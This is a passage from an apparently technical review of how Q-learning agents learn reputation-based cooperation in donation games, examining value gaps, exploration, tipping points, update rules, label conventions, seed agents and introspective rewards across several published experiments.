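The effect on a reading depends on the norm. Suppose an agent uses Smit and Santos's update rule with b = 10 and c = 1, everyone else is a discriminator, and nobody makes errors. Under simple standing, refusing a bad partner is worth 5 on average and helping one is worth 4.5, because either action earns a good label. The difference between the two entries has a calculated standard deviation of about 1.7. If the agent tried both actions equally often, helping would have the higher value in nearly 40% of readings, so many agents would appear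 to be unconditional cooperators even though refusing is the better action.

The same reading is reliable under stern judging. Helping a bad partner earns a bad label, so the payoffs credited to helping are −1 and 0, while those credited to refusing are 0 and 10. Once the effect of the starting values has faded, the entry for helping cannot exceed the entry for refusing.

In their stability proof, Geng and colleagues use the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best actions in any row, which also gives a way to judge how secure a greedy strategy is. No greedy action can change as long as every entry stays within half that gap of its settled value. With the value gaps from the previous section, entries can be off by almost 2 under stern judging but only 0.5 under simple standing.

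Small gaps are also linked to unstable strategies in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network estimates the values. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) examined why agents' greedy actions keep changing as they learn to play Atari games. The greedy actions changed much less often under an algorithm that widens the gaps by artificially lowering the values of inferior actions. Even an agent that played Pong almost perfectly could keep changing its greedy action when several actions were worth nearly the same. The network's approximation errors contribute to these changes. A Q-table has no such errors, but sampling noise can still reverse a small gap between its values.

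Researchers can address this by reporting the gaps alongside the strategy counts. Geng and colleagues derive the gaps each strategy should produce, but their simulation results track the strategies rather than the gaps. Anastassacos and colleagues, like Smit and Santos, report which strategies their agents learned but not the gaps behind them.

### Entries that agents seldom update

An agent updates the entry for a situation and action only after taking that action in that situation. In a population that mostly cooperates, some of these pairs almost never occur, so their entries can stay close to their starting values or reflect how other agents behaved much earlier.

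Suppose all agents are discriminators under stern judging and explore at a rate of 0.1. An agent then does the opposite of its greedy action in 5% of encounters. Each slip earns a bad label, so about 5% of agents are bad at any time. An agent meets a bad partner in about one encounter in 20 and helps that partner one time in 20, or about once in 400 encounters overall. The assignment error of 0.1% in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment barely affects this figure.

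If the table also includes the agent's own label, it splits these rare cases between two rows. A bad agent helps a bad partner only about once in 8,000 encounters. Over 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each, the entry for this case would get about 250 updates. At a learning rate of 0.01, its starting value would still have a weight of about 8%.

Smit and Santos's runs were shorter, and dividing the population into groups makes some situations rarer still. Each agent is a donor about 5,000 times in a run, and a member of the five-agent minority meets a partner from its own group in about 400 of those turns. If everyone is a discriminator under stern judging and exploration works as above, fewer than 30 of those partners are bad, and the agent helps one of them only once or twice. Even at a learning rate of 0.1, the table entry for helping a bad partner from its own group would keep about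 three quarters of its starting value. The agent may get more experience with such partners early on, before the others have become discriminators, but it would then be learning from a population that behaves differently.

An entry that is too high tends to correct itself. If an agent overestimates the value of helping bad partners, helping becomes its greedy action, and the payoffs soon lower the estimate. If it underestimates that value, it helps them, and so updates the entry, only when it explores. The digit for that row may still be correct, but the gap between the row's two entries may depend more on their starting values than on the agent's experience.

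Ties also cause a problem when a row has never been updated. Geng and colleagues' agents choose at random between actions with equal values, but software that searches for the highest value often returns the first one it finds. Defection is action 0 in both codes, so it would usually come first. A row with two equal starting values could then count as defection, although the agent has learned nothing about that situation.

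Visit counts would show which digits are based on experience. Geng and colleagues give the probability that an entry comes up at least once in a batch of B encounters as 1 − (1 − p)^B, where p is its probability in a single encounter. In a batch of 64, the size they used in their indirect reciprocity simulation, an entry with p = 1/400 has a 15% chance of appearing. They describe the values they derive for unvisited situations as counterfactual. Neither Anastassacos and colleagues nor Smit and Santos report how often their agents visited each entry.

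### Exploration and the time of reading

The greedy strategy is what an agent would do without exploration. With an exploration rate of 0.1, an agent whose greedy strategy is to always defect still cooperates in 5% of encounters. A population of discriminators under stern judging cooperates in only about 90% of encounters, because its members sometimes refuse good partners and sometimes meet bad ones. A cooperation rate of 90% could therefore mean that every agent has learned to discriminate.

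Low cooperation rates need the same care. Smit and Santos measured about 10% cooperation under image scoring, where their stability analysis predicts none. If their exploring agents choose between the two actions at random, exploration would produce about 5% cooperation even if every agent's greedy strategy were to defect. The rest must then come from agents that had another greedy strategy at least part of the time, but the average does not show which strategy.

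One remedy is to report the greedy strategy and the actual cooperation rate together. Another is to reduce exploration during the run. Geng and colleagues lowered the exploration rate from 1 to 0.01 in their reputation simulation, so their agents acted entirely at random at the start and followed their greedy strategies in 99.5% of choices by the end.

The strategy read from a table depends on when it is read, because the values keep changing. In the worked example in the previous section, a learner surrounded by discriminators had a table that favoured defection until the 45th update of each entry. Anyone reading the table before then would have classified the learner as a defector, although it was still learning the value of a good label.

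Some populations never settle on one strategy. In another of Geng and colleagues' simulations, agents played a repeated donation game and learned which of 100 ready-made strategies to use, each a rule for responding to the partner's previous move. The population first favoured always defect, then tit-for-tat, then generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection. It then cycled between generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and the reverse of tit-for-tat. Cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout the cycle, so the cooperation rate did not reveal the changes in strategy. Reading the value tables once would have shown only whichever of the three strategies was most common at that moment.

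Reading the tables at several times would reveal such changes. Geng and colleagues did this for their reputation experiments and plotted the shares of defectors and of agents with each of the leading eight strategies over time. Anastassacos and colleagues plotted cooperation over time, but their strategy counts cover only the policies the learners converged on.

### Averages and strategies that look alike

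Suppose that half of a population are discriminators and the other half are mirror discriminators, which help bad partners and refuse good ones. Exploration aside, the population helps half of its good partners and half of its bad ones. On average, it behaves like a population that ignores labels and donates at random, although every agent uses the labels. Averaging the Q-tables would be just as misleading, because positive gaps in one half would cancel negative gaps in the other.

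Counting strategies avoids this, provided that each run is counted separately. A strategy with a frequency of 50% across all runs could belong to half the agents in every run or to all the agents in half the runs. Smit and Santos show each of their 50 runs in a heat map, with the frequency of each strategy in each group and the resulting level of cooperation. When they used stern judging within groups and simple standing between them, the runs fell into three patterns that occurred about equally often. The average cooperation under that norm, 61%, would not have revealed these patterns on its own. The heat map labels only strategies that reach a frequency threshold of 25%, so it is less informative about rare ones.

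Even a complete record of behaviour may not distinguish two strategies if they differ only in a situation that rarely arises. A discriminator and an unconditional cooperator both cooperate with good partners, so only their encounters with bad partners can show a difference. When 5% of partners are bad, that is about two encounters in 40, and exploration may obscure the difference in one of them.

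The opposite happens under the all-bad norm. With assignment errors of 0.1%, both players have bad labels in 99.8% of encounters, so agents almost always use only the first row of their tables. Any strategy whose code begins with 0, including always defect and the discriminator, then amounts to defection in practice. An agent would use the row for two good labels about twice in 2 million encounters. Strategy counts under this norm could therefore include many different strategies even when all the agents behave the same way.

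Researchers can create the missing encounters by pairing an agent with partners whose labels they choose. *SODE* (2026), a framework for testing language-model agents, pairs an agent with strangers who have high, medium or low public reputations. Each pair plays a single round, so the agent cannot be responding to how the partner treated it earlier. The cooperation rates at the three levels measure the agent's sensitivity to reputation. A separate test varies whether the agent knows that others will see its action.

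A similar test would work with Q-learners, but its usefulness depends on whether learning and exploration are switched on. With both off, it would only repeat the greedy reading. With exploration on, it would measure how often agents help bad partners, without a long wait for such partners to appear. With learning on, it would also give rarely updated entries the updates they lack, although planting many partners would change the environment the agent learns in. Anastassacos and colleagues, Smit and Santos, and Geng and colleagues do not report such a test.

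### Cooperation when the two values are equal

Learning can also settle where cooperation and defection have exactly equal values in the table. The two identical learners from the previous section, who cooperate without labels although defecting earns a higher payoff, end up in this state. Geng and colleagues call it a pseudo-equilibrium because it lies on the boundary between tables where cooperation has the higher value and tables where defection does. Updates on either side of the boundary push the values back towards it.

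The state persists because agents seldom update the action they are not using. In the equations with b = 5, c = 1 and an exploration rate of 0.1, the value of defecting rises by only about 0.05α per round on average while cooperation is the greedy action, and the value of cooperating barely changes. Once defection is the greedy action, its value falls by about 3.3α per round, while the value of cooperating falls by only 0.22α.

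The values therefore return to the cooperative side about 66 times as fast as they leave it. Geng and colleagues give the share of time for which cooperation is the greedy action as

w = 1/2 + [1 / (2(1 − ε))] × √[(b(1 − ε)² − c) / (b − c)].

In this example, w is about 98.5%. After allowing for exploration, the agents cooperate in about 94% of rounds and earn 3.75 per round on average. Both entries converge to that payoff divided by 1 − γ.

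When exploration is very rare, the learners reach this state if cooperation starts as the greedy action or if its starting value is above zero, which is the long-run value of mutual defection. Frequent exploration removes the state because both actions then receive similar numbers of updates. With b = 2 and c = 1, Geng and colleagues found the state at an exploration rate of 0.01, but only mutual defection remained at 0.5.

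A greedy reading would classify both agents as unconditional cooperators at almost any moment, and further readings would usually give the same result. The value gap would reveal the problem, because it would be 0 instead of −c, the gap in a correct table.

Another way to detect the state is to fix the partner's behaviour and let the agent keep learning. If the partner kept cooperating in 95% of rounds whatever happened, the value of defecting would rise until it exceeded the value of cooperating by 1, and the agent would become a defector. An agent that had learned to help good partners under stern judging would keep helping them among fixed discriminators, provided its table included its own label, because helping is the better action there.

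The boundary state does not explain every population of learners with low exploration. Anastassacos and colleagues' ten agents explored at a rate of 0.1, far below the threshold for this state, yet they mostly learned to defect at b = 5 and c = 1. A likely reason is that their tables were not identical. Two identical learners switch to defection together, so each immediately loses the other's donations. An agent that switches alone in a group of ten still receives donations from the others, which keeps its value for defecting high.

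## Why learners may miss a cooperative outcome that is stable

A proof that discrimination is stable starts with a population that already discriminates and shows that no agent gains by changing. Learners start with tables that contain nothing about labels, and each agent has to find out what a good label is worth while the others are still changing how they respond to it. They may therefore fail to reach cooperation even if it would last once they had it.

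Under stern judging, a population can settle on either universal discrimination or universal defection. Anastassacos and colleagues compare this to a stag hunt, and their experiment provides the first evidence of which outcome Q-learners reach.

### The 2021 baseline

Anastassacos and colleagues imposed stern judging on ten Q-learners playing the two-sided game. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a constant exploration rate of 0.1. They kept c at 1, varied b, and used 20 random seeds for each setting. They measured cooperation by the average reward over the second half of the episodes.

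With a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 10, the population reached about 40% cooperation. With a ratio of 5, stern judging did hardly any better than an ineffective norm, and the agents mostly learned to defect regardless of the reputation labels. Evolutionary models had predicted much more cooperation for ten agents at a ratio of 5. Anastassacos and colleagues give the prediction as 75% in one passage and 70% in another, citing *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* for the higher figure.

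That prediction comes from a model of finite populations in which agents copy successful neighbours and chance plays a part, so a population can leave defection as well as resist it. The learners thus fell short of a model that already included the move from defection to cooperation, though through imitation rather than individual learning. An imitator that copies a discriminator takes over its responses to both labels at once, while a Q-learner has to learn each response separately, from rewards that depend on what the others are doing at the time.

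The average of 40% could describe two different situations. Some of the 20 runs may have reached full discrimination while the rest ended in defection, or every run may have hovered around 40%. At this exploration rate, discriminators cooperate in about 90% of encounters and defectors in about 5%, so eight runs of full discrimination and 12 of defection would average 39%. In the first situation, the learners sometimes find the cooperative equilibrium and stay there, while in the second they never settle there.

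Instability probably does not explain the failure. Cooperation was stable as long as the discount factor γ exceeded c/b, and γ was 0.99, while c/b was 0.2 at the lower benefit-to-cost ratio and 0.1 at the higher one. This assumes that the agents' tables included their own labels, which is unclear from the paper.

Anastassacos and colleagues offer two explanations besides the existence of the second equilibrium. First, learners value each action as if the other agents will keep behaving as they do now, which makes defection look better than it is. Second, behaviour is volatile early on, so an agent's first experiences don't reliably predict the strategies it will face later. Both points may help explain why cooperation is hard to learn. But they apply to independent Q-learners in general, including those that did reach cooperation in later experiments, so they can't by themselves explain why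 agents learn to cooperate in one experiment and not in another.

### How many discriminators it takes

Without discounting, as the first section showed, helping a good partner pays once the share x of discriminators among an agent's partners exceeds c/b, if the rest always defect. A Q-learner also discounts the benefit of a good label by one round. If its table includes both labels, its value gap towards a good partner under stern judging is

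Q(s, C) − Q(s, D) = γxb − c,

which is positive when x > c/(γb). With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.202. It falls to 0.101 at b = 10 and rises to 0.505 at b = 2.

In a group of ten, each agent has nine possible partners. Two discriminators among the nine make x = 0.222, which would be enough at b = 5 without exploration or the occasional wrong label. Both reduce the difference in how discriminators treat good and bad partners, and at the rates Anastassacos and colleagues used, they raise the threshold to 0.225. With two discriminators, helping then lowers an agent's payoff by 0.01, so the agent needs three. At b = 10 the threshold is 0.112, and since one partner in nine is 0.111, an agent needs two. When Anastassacos and colleagues later placed fixed discriminators among the learners at b = 5, cooperation rose suddenly once the discriminators made up 20% of the population,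 which is close to the calculated share.

The calculation assumes that every agent who isn't a discriminator defects. This is false early in learning, when some agents happen to help bad partners and refuse good ones. Each of these agents cancels out one discriminator, so x must be the share of partners who help only the good minus the share who help only the bad. If each agent starts with a random greedy action towards good partners and another towards bad ones, the two shares are equal on average and a good label brings no benefit. Among nine partners, a surplus of at least three discriminators occurs by chance about 12% of the time, and a surplus of at least two about 24% of the time. Among 499 partners, the surplus needed at b = 5 is about 112, which is about seven standard deviations above the average, so a large population will almost never start beyond the threshold.

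The threshold also does not measure how quickly agents learn to cooperate. In the earlier worked example, where every partner was a discriminator, cooperating overtook defecting after 45 updates of each entry. The figures below extend that example to smaller shares of discriminators, with everything else unchanged.

| Share of discriminators | Settled value gap towards a good partner | Updates before cooperation has the higher value |
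|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.95 | 45 |
| 50% | 1.48 | 97 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 194 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 272 |
| 20% | −0.01 | never |

While the agent's table gives defection the higher value, the agent defects except when it explores. If its partners are at the same stage of learning, they defect too, and the share of discriminators falls while the agent is still learning the value of a good label. A population can therefore start with a share of discriminators above the threshold and still end in defection. The more slowly agents learn the value of a good label, relative to how quickly they learn that refusing to donate saves the cost, the higher that starting share must be for cooperation to last.

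### Five hundred learners under five norms

*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026), a three-page summary of a doctoral project, reports a more encouraging result than the baseline from five years earlier. It simulates a larger population of 500 ε-greedy Q-learners. Random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and each agent sees its own label and its partner's. A central observer assigns new labels according to one of five norms.

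Under stern judging and simple standing, the agents learned to discriminate and cooperation became established. Under image scoring, shunning and the all-bad norm, the populations consistently collapsed into defection. Chiva Gil concludes that reputation systems can promote cooperation among learners far better than earlier work had suggested, and that the design choices that matter are the learning algorithm and the state representation. *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) had already provided some evidence for this, with stern judging sustaining cooperation in populations divided into two groups.

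Two of the three collapses follow from the value gaps in the earlier section, since discriminators are not stable under image scoring or the all-bad norm. The third is under shunning, where discriminators are stable. But a donor can earn a good label under shunning only by helping a good partner, and a population of defectors has almost none. With the exploration and error rates of the 2021 experiment, about one defector in a thousand would have a good label at any time, compared with half of them under stern judging. The agents would therefore rarely get to help a good partner, which is the only action that could let them learn the value of a good label.

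It is also hard to tell whether learners under shunning have failed to discriminate from how often they cooperate. At those same rates, a population of only discriminators would have about 2% good members and cooperate in about 7% of encounters, compared with 5% for a population of defectors. A learning curve close to zero is therefore consistent with either population, but the learners' greedy strategies would distinguish them.

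Under the two successful norms, discriminating and defecting strategies competed at first, but once enough agents had become discriminators, the rest followed quickly. The incentives behind the tipping-point calculation would produce this pattern. Ignoring errors and exploration, a discriminator earns (xb − c)/(2 − x) more per encounter than a defector, where x is the fraction of the population that discriminates and the denominator reflects how many partners have a good label. At b = 5, this advantage is 0.29 when x is 0.3 and 1.43 when x is 0.6, and it approaches 4 as x approaches 1. Progress should therefore be slow and easily reversed just above the threshold, and much faster later.

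Chiva Gil also found that stern judging needed fewer discriminators than simple standing to tip learners into cooperation. The formula x > c/(γb) can't explain this, since it is the same for both norms. The norms differ in how they treat agents who help bad partners. When 30% of partners discriminate, helping a bad partner is worse than refusing by about 2.5 under stern judging and by 1 under simple standing. More learners are therefore likely to drift into helping everyone under simple standing, and agents who help everyone add nothing to the value of a good label. This explanation is plausible, but the summary does not break down the strategies in a way that would confirm it.

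### How agents apply their updates

Chiva Gil compared four versions of the learning rule under stern judging, at benefit-to-cost ratios from 2 to 8. The summary calls them online Q, online SARSA, average batch Q and sequential batch Q. If these names have their usual meanings, an online learner updates its table after every encounter. SARSA's target uses the value of the action the agent takes next, while Q-learning's uses the highest value available. A batch learner stores several experiences before updating. Average batch Q then averages them, so each entry changes once per batch, while sequential batch Q works through them one at a time, so an entry the agent used often changes many times.

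None of these choices changes the best response to a population of discriminators. For instance, replacing Q-learning with SARSA leaves the settled gap between the two actions' values at γb − c, because a good label adds the same amount to both values and therefore to the target, whichever action comes next. If one version reaches cooperation more often than another, the difference must come from how the values change before they settle.

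According to Chiva Gil, versions did better if their updates had more random variation or if the effective learning rate depended on how often the agent used an entry, as it does in sequential batches. For example, if an agent with a learning rate of 0.01 uses one entry 100 times in a batch and another five times, sequential updates move the first entry 63% of the way to its target and the second 5%, provided the targets stay fixed. With averaging, both move 1% of the way.

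One likely reason this helps cooperation is the uneven updating that Geng and colleagues described for two learners without reputations, which makes the value of defecting drop quickly once defection spreads. In a population with reputations, the same updating could lead enough agents to cooperate again that a good label begins to bring an agent more than the agent gives up to earn it.

The same mechanism can keep agents cooperating when defection is the better action, so it could produce misleading results. In Chiva Gil's comparison of norms, the collapse of cooperation under the all-bad norm is evidence against this. Labels carry no information under that norm, so cooperation that did not rely on labels should have survived. The comparison of the four learning rules lacks this check because it covers only stern judging.

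Anastassacos and colleagues also had their agents store an episode of experience before learning from it. They give the update for a single experience but do not say whether the agents averaged the stored experiences or learned from them one at a time. The update rule would be a good explanation of the 2021 failure if the agents averaged them, but a poor one if they learned from them one at a time, because that is close to the version that worked well for Chiva Gil.

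### Noise as a way out of defection

Random variation can help learners escape defection, which is an equilibrium. An idealized learner that always moves by the expected update stays at defection once it has settled there. A real learner updates from a handful of encounters, and a lucky run can raise the value of cooperating above that of defecting. Geng and colleagues worked out that when updates are averaged over a batch of B experiences, these fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√B.

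They tested the consequences in a one-shot stag hunt without labels. Two cooperators earned 4 each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone cooperator got 0 and its partner 2. The learner started by defecting and played against a copy of itself, with a learning rate α of 0.1 and exploration fixed at 0.1. Over 100 runs, learners with smaller batches moved to cooperation sooner, while those with large batches stayed stuck in defection.

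In the theory behind the simulation, the rate of escape from defection falls exponentially with B/α. For these payoffs and this exploration rate, the formula implies that ten more experiences per batch make escape about a hundred times rarer. Leaving cooperation is rarer still, because its exponent is about 40 times as large, so a learner that escapes defection tends not to return to it. Geng and colleagues show that, when exploration is rare, noise favours cooperation in the long run if cooperating is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Discriminators at b/c = 5 would meet a similar condition against defectors, since they need to make up only about a fifth of the population, rather than half, to do better than defectors.

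Barfuss and Meylahn reported a related effect in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2023). Chiva Gil cites this paper, along with other work on two learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, as consistent with the findings on stochastic updates.

Two learners, or one learner and its copy, can reach cooperation more easily than a population can. When a learner in the stag hunt cooperates by chance, its copy cooperates at the same moment, so the new behaviour is rewarded immediately. In a group of ten separate learners, an agent that begins to discriminate by chance gains nothing unless two or three others do so before it reverts. Noise can also push a small group that has just passed the threshold back below it.

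Some evidence suggests that the effect survives in larger groups. Geng and colleagues had 105 learners play a public goods game on networks. The learners reached cooperation sooner when each belonged to fewer groups and so collected fewer experiences between updates. However, the game had no reputations, and the learners had a different reason to cooperate, because their environment improved or deteriorated depending on how many of them did.

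Geng and colleagues ran a separate set of simulations with reputations, one for each of the leading eight norms. All the agents started with tables that favoured defection, and in each case the population could converge on the cooperative strategy for that norm. The eight include stern judging and simple standing, so these runs bear on the 2021 result. They show that Q-learners can leave universal defection, but how easily they do so is unclear. The paper does not give the settings of these runs or the proportion that succeeded, and it did not vary the batch size in a game with reputations.

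Agents whose table favours defection also need not start by defecting. In the image-scoring simulation of Geng and colleagues, the agents began by acting at random. Random play gives every entry some early updates, but agents cannot learn the value of a label from it, because agents who act at random treat good and bad partners alike. With exploration at rate ε, the tipping point rises to c/[γb(1 − ε)]. At b/c = 5, that is 0.40 when ε is 0.5. Above an ε of about 0.8, agents would have no reason to help even if the whole population were discriminators, so discrimination can become established only after exploration has fallen.

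### Weighing the explanations

The experiments differ in almost everything that might matter, as the table shows.

| | Anastassacos and colleagues | Chiva Gil | Geng and colleagues, leading eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of learners | 10 | 500 | not stated |
| Labels in the agent's state | described in two ways | own and partner's | own and partner's |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | not stated | not stated |
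| Exploration | constant at 0.1 | rate not stated | not stated |
| Updates | from a stored episode | four versions compared | averaged over a batch |
| Starting tables | not stated | not stated | defection favoured |
| Outcome under stern judging | little cooperation at b/c = 5, about 40% at 10 | cooperation | can reach cooperation |

As noted earlier, the later results with seed agents suggest that the 2021 agents saw both their own labels and their partners'. If so, their state held at least as much information as Chiva Gil's, and state design, which would be the simplest explanation, probably doesn't account for the failure. If they saw only their partners' labels, cooperation would not have been stable, and the negligible difference between norms at b/c = 5 would be expected.

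Population size alone seems a weak explanation. If small groups benefit from lucky starts, ten learners should have found cooperation more easily than 500, but the opposite happened. Anastassacos and colleagues also found that the share of seed agents needed to tip a population stayed the same as they changed its size, which suggests that proportions matter more than numbers. Size could still affect how long cooperation lasts. In a group of ten, one agent that changes its strategy moves the share of discriminators its partners face by 11 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 points in a group of 500.

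A constant exploration rate of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.202 to 0.225. The change is small, but in a group of ten it happens to raise the number of discriminators needed from two to three. The rarity of exploration may matter more, because a defecting agent tries cooperating with a good partner in only one of 20 such encounters and so takes longer to discover the benefits of a good label.

The update rule and the noise it produces seem the most promising explanation, because Chiva Gil varied the rule directly and found that it mattered. The formula for the stag hunt gives a rough idea of how much learners could differ. In that formula, escape becomes harder as B/α, the batch size divided by the learning rate, grows. In the reputation simulation for which Geng and colleagues report their settings, the batch size is 64 and the learning rate is 0.1, so the ratio is 640. For the 2021 learners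 it would be 100 if they took their experiences one at a time, and up to 20,000 if they averaged a full episode of 200. The formula was derived for a different game, so these ratios don't predict escape rates here. But the 2021 experiment could fall at either end of that range, depending on a detail missing from its description.

A direct test would first rerun the 2021 experiment with tables already set to the values that discriminators would settle on, changing nothing else, to see whether cooperation persists. If the ten learners drifted into defection, cooperation was never stable for them, and the labels in their state would be the first thing to check. If they kept discriminating, the original problem was reaching cooperation. Further runs starting with one discriminator, then two, then three, would locate the actual tipping point, which should be near three if the calculation above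 is right.

The remaining explanations could then be separated by returning to the original starting tables, fixing b/c at 5, and running every combination of averaged or sequential updates, 10 or 500 learners, and constant or falling exploration. Each agent would need the same number of encounters in both population sizes, so that changing the size does not also change how much experience each agent gets. The all-bad norm would have to be run alongside stern judging to detect cooperation that does not depend on labels. The results should include the number of runs that reach cooperation as well as the average cooperation rate.

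## Agreeing on what a label means, and ways to steer learners

Learners that stop defecting still have to agree on which label deserves help. In a learner's table, "good" and "bad" are only 1 and 0, and neither is worth more until agents start to treat them differently. A population could cooperate by helping partners labelled 1 or, under some norms, those labelled 0. Anastassacos and colleagues regard this as a separate coordination problem, and they tested two ways of steering learners through it.

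### Swapping the labels

Every combination of a norm and a strategy has a mirror image that swaps the two labels but leaves the agents' behavior unchanged. Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, illustrate this with labels called blue and red. Agents with the mirror-image rules would help the same partners but think of them as blue instead of red.

A norm's mirror image, the same norm with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged, is easy to find from its four-digit code. The first two digits cover defection and the last two cooperation, and the digit for a partner labelled 0 comes first in each pair. Exchanging the labels swaps the digits within each pair, because the partners' labels have changed, and flips every digit between 0 and 1, because the donors' new labels have changed too.

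| | Stern judging | Simple standing |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1001 | 1011 |
| After swapping the digits within each pair | 0110 | 0111 |
| After changing every digit | 1001 | 1000 |

Swapping the labels 0 and 1 leaves stern judging unchanged. The same swap turns simple standing into a different norm, under which a donor gets a 1 only for refusing a partner labelled 0. Four of the 16 norms (1001, 0110, 1010 and 0101) are unchanged by the swap, and stern judging is the only one of them that rewards helping a good partner and penalizes refusing one.

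Exchanging the labels reverses a strategy's four digits, so the discriminator, 0101, becomes the mirror discriminator, 1010. A population of mirror discriminators under stern judging therefore cooperates as fully as a population of discriminators, but nearly everyone has the label 0. An appendix to *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) gives the general result that if the share of agents labelled 1 follows a path over time, the share labelled 0 follows the same path when the labels are exchanged, and both versions are equally stable.

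Theorists usually keep one version and discard the other as a duplicate. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) reduces 1,048,576 combinations of norms and strategies to 524,800 this way. This does no harm when the whole population starts with one strategy. Learners, however, can drift towards either version, and members of the same population can drift towards different ones.

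Simple standing doesn't cause this problem. Under simple standing, a mirror discriminator gets a 0 for refusing a partner labelled 1 and a 1 for helping a partner labelled 0. Its label keeps changing, so about half the population has each label at any time and agents help in only half of their encounters. The arrangement is also unstable, because a donor who meets a partner labelled 0 gets a 1 whether it helps or refuses, so it saves the cost by refusing.

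Chiva Gil's learners needed fewer discriminators to reach cooperation under stern judging than under simple standing. Simple standing has only one workable convention, which might make coordination easier, but stern judging penalizes helping bad partners more strongly, and that may matter more than its second convention.

### What happens in a divided population

Under stern judging, a discriminator always gets a 1, because it helps partners labelled 1 and refuses to help those labelled 0. A mirror discriminator does the opposite and always gets a 0. Peña and colleagues call a norm consistent if it gives a good label to exactly those agents who act as the accompanying strategy prescribes. Stern judging is consistent with the discriminator, and only one other norm among the leading eight is consistent with its own strategy.

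In a mixed population, this precision divides the agents into two camps. Errors aside, all discriminators have label 1 and all mirror discriminators have label 0, so each camp helps its own members and refuses everyone else. If a share m of the population are discriminators and the rest mirror discriminators, agents help in m² + (1 − m)² of their encounters. Cooperation is 68% when the camps are split 80 to 20, and 50% when they are equal.

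An even split also makes defection attractive. With b = 5 and c = 1 in the two-sided game, a member of either camp earns 4 from half its partners and nothing from the rest, for an average of 2. An agent that refuses to help anyone gets the label 0 after meeting one camp and 1 after meeting the other. Half of its partners help it whichever label it has, so it earns 2.5 on average. By calculation, defecting remains the best response until one camp contains about 60% of the population. Above that, agents do best by joining the larger camp.

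The image-scoring simulation of Geng and colleagues avoided this problem because it banned agents from helping bad partners, which made the mirror discriminator impossible. Anastassacos and colleagues did not fix the meaning of the labels.

### Seed agents

Their first remedy was to place seed agents among the learners. These agents always played the discriminator strategy and never learned. The runs had five times as many episodes as the unaided ten-agent runs at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, but the set-up was otherwise the same.

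Cooperation jumped when seeds made up 20% of the population, close to the tipping point calculated in the previous section. Each learner that begins to discriminate raises the share of discriminators that the others face, which probably explains why the change was sudden.

The learners converged on the seeds' own strategy. They could have earned just as much if everyone had cooperated unconditionally, but under stern judging an agent that helps a bad partner loses its good label. No mirror discriminators remained at the end. Anastassacos and colleagues take this as evidence that the seeds had settled what the labels meant. They also suggest that the seeds limited how much learners could defect without being punished and made the outcomes less variable.

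Two seeds do not rule out the mirror convention, however. If all eight learners had become mirror discriminators, each would have had seven partners who rewarded the label 0 and two who rewarded the label 1, so it would have had no reason to switch. By the same calculation, four seeds would be needed to make that outcome unstable. Two were probably enough because the learners began without a convention, while the seeds favoured the label 1 from the first episode. Two seeds might fail in a population that had already settled on the opposite meaning.

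Anastassacos and colleagues also added seeds under the all-bad norm and concluded that seeding helps only when the norm is effective. But nearly everyone has a bad label under that norm, and the seeds were discriminators, which refuse bad partners, so they hardly helped anyone. The result shows that discriminating seeds need informative labels, but not what a few unconditional helpers would have achieved.

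The remedy is more practical in some settings than in others. Anastassacos and colleagues point out that software bots may be cheap to add to a virtual environment, but a system whose members must be physically present may have no room for a fixed share of reliable agents.

### An introspective reward

The second remedy changes what learners are paid for. After each encounter, the program also calculates what the agent would have earned by playing against itself. It then combines the two payoffs:

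R = αU + (1 − α)S

Here U is the payoff from the actual encounter and S is the payoff from the imagined one. The imagined encounter uses the agent's current label but does not change it. Anastassacos and colleagues call this introspection, because an agent receives a higher reward if its strategy would work well against an agent like itself.

Their description of α conflicts with the formula. In the formula, α is the weight on the actual payoff, so α = 1 would mean no introspection. But they describe α = 1 as the maximum level of introspection, which overwhelms the signal from the environment and leaves cooperation close to 50%. They also say in one passage that cooperation peaks at α = 0.8 and in another that the optimal level is 0.6. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to settle both points, because a value of 0.6 puts 60% of the reward on introspection according to the description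 and 40% according to the formula. The calculations below follow the description.

At α = 0.6, learners used conditional strategies almost 90% of the time, but introspection alone never raised cooperation above 75%. Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the shortfall to disagreement about what the labels meant. Some agents became discriminators and others mirror discriminators, and this split occasionally allowed unconditional defection to return.

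Introspection cannot settle the disagreement because it rewards both camps equally. A discriminator under stern judging normally has the label 1, so when it meets itself, it sees a partner labelled 1, helps, and receives b − c. A mirror discriminator normally has the label 0, so it also helps itself and receives b − c. Only the actual encounters give members of the smaller camp a reason to switch, and putting 60% of the reward on introspection shrinks that incentive to 40% of its former size.

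The reported averages do not show how much of the shortfall came from this division. A population of 90% discriminators and 10% unconditional defectors, all exploring at a rate of 0.1, would cooperate in only about 76% of encounters, even though everyone who used the labels would agree on their meaning. Replacing the defectors with mirror discriminators gives the same figure. The strategy counts show that both conventions occurred, but if the counts combine agents from all runs, some runs may have agreed on one convention and some on the other. Counts for each run would show how often a single population was divided.

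Combining the remedies gave the best evidence that labels were part of the problem. With α = 0.6 and only 5% seeds, Anastassacos and colleagues obtained at least 90% cooperation, which is about the most a population of discriminators can achieve at this exploration rate. Since 5% of ten agents is half an agent, the result must come from a larger population, such as 20 agents with one seed. One seed in 20 is far too few to make discrimination worthwhile on its own. Presumably, introspection overcame the attraction of defection and the seed steered the learners towards one meaning of the labels.

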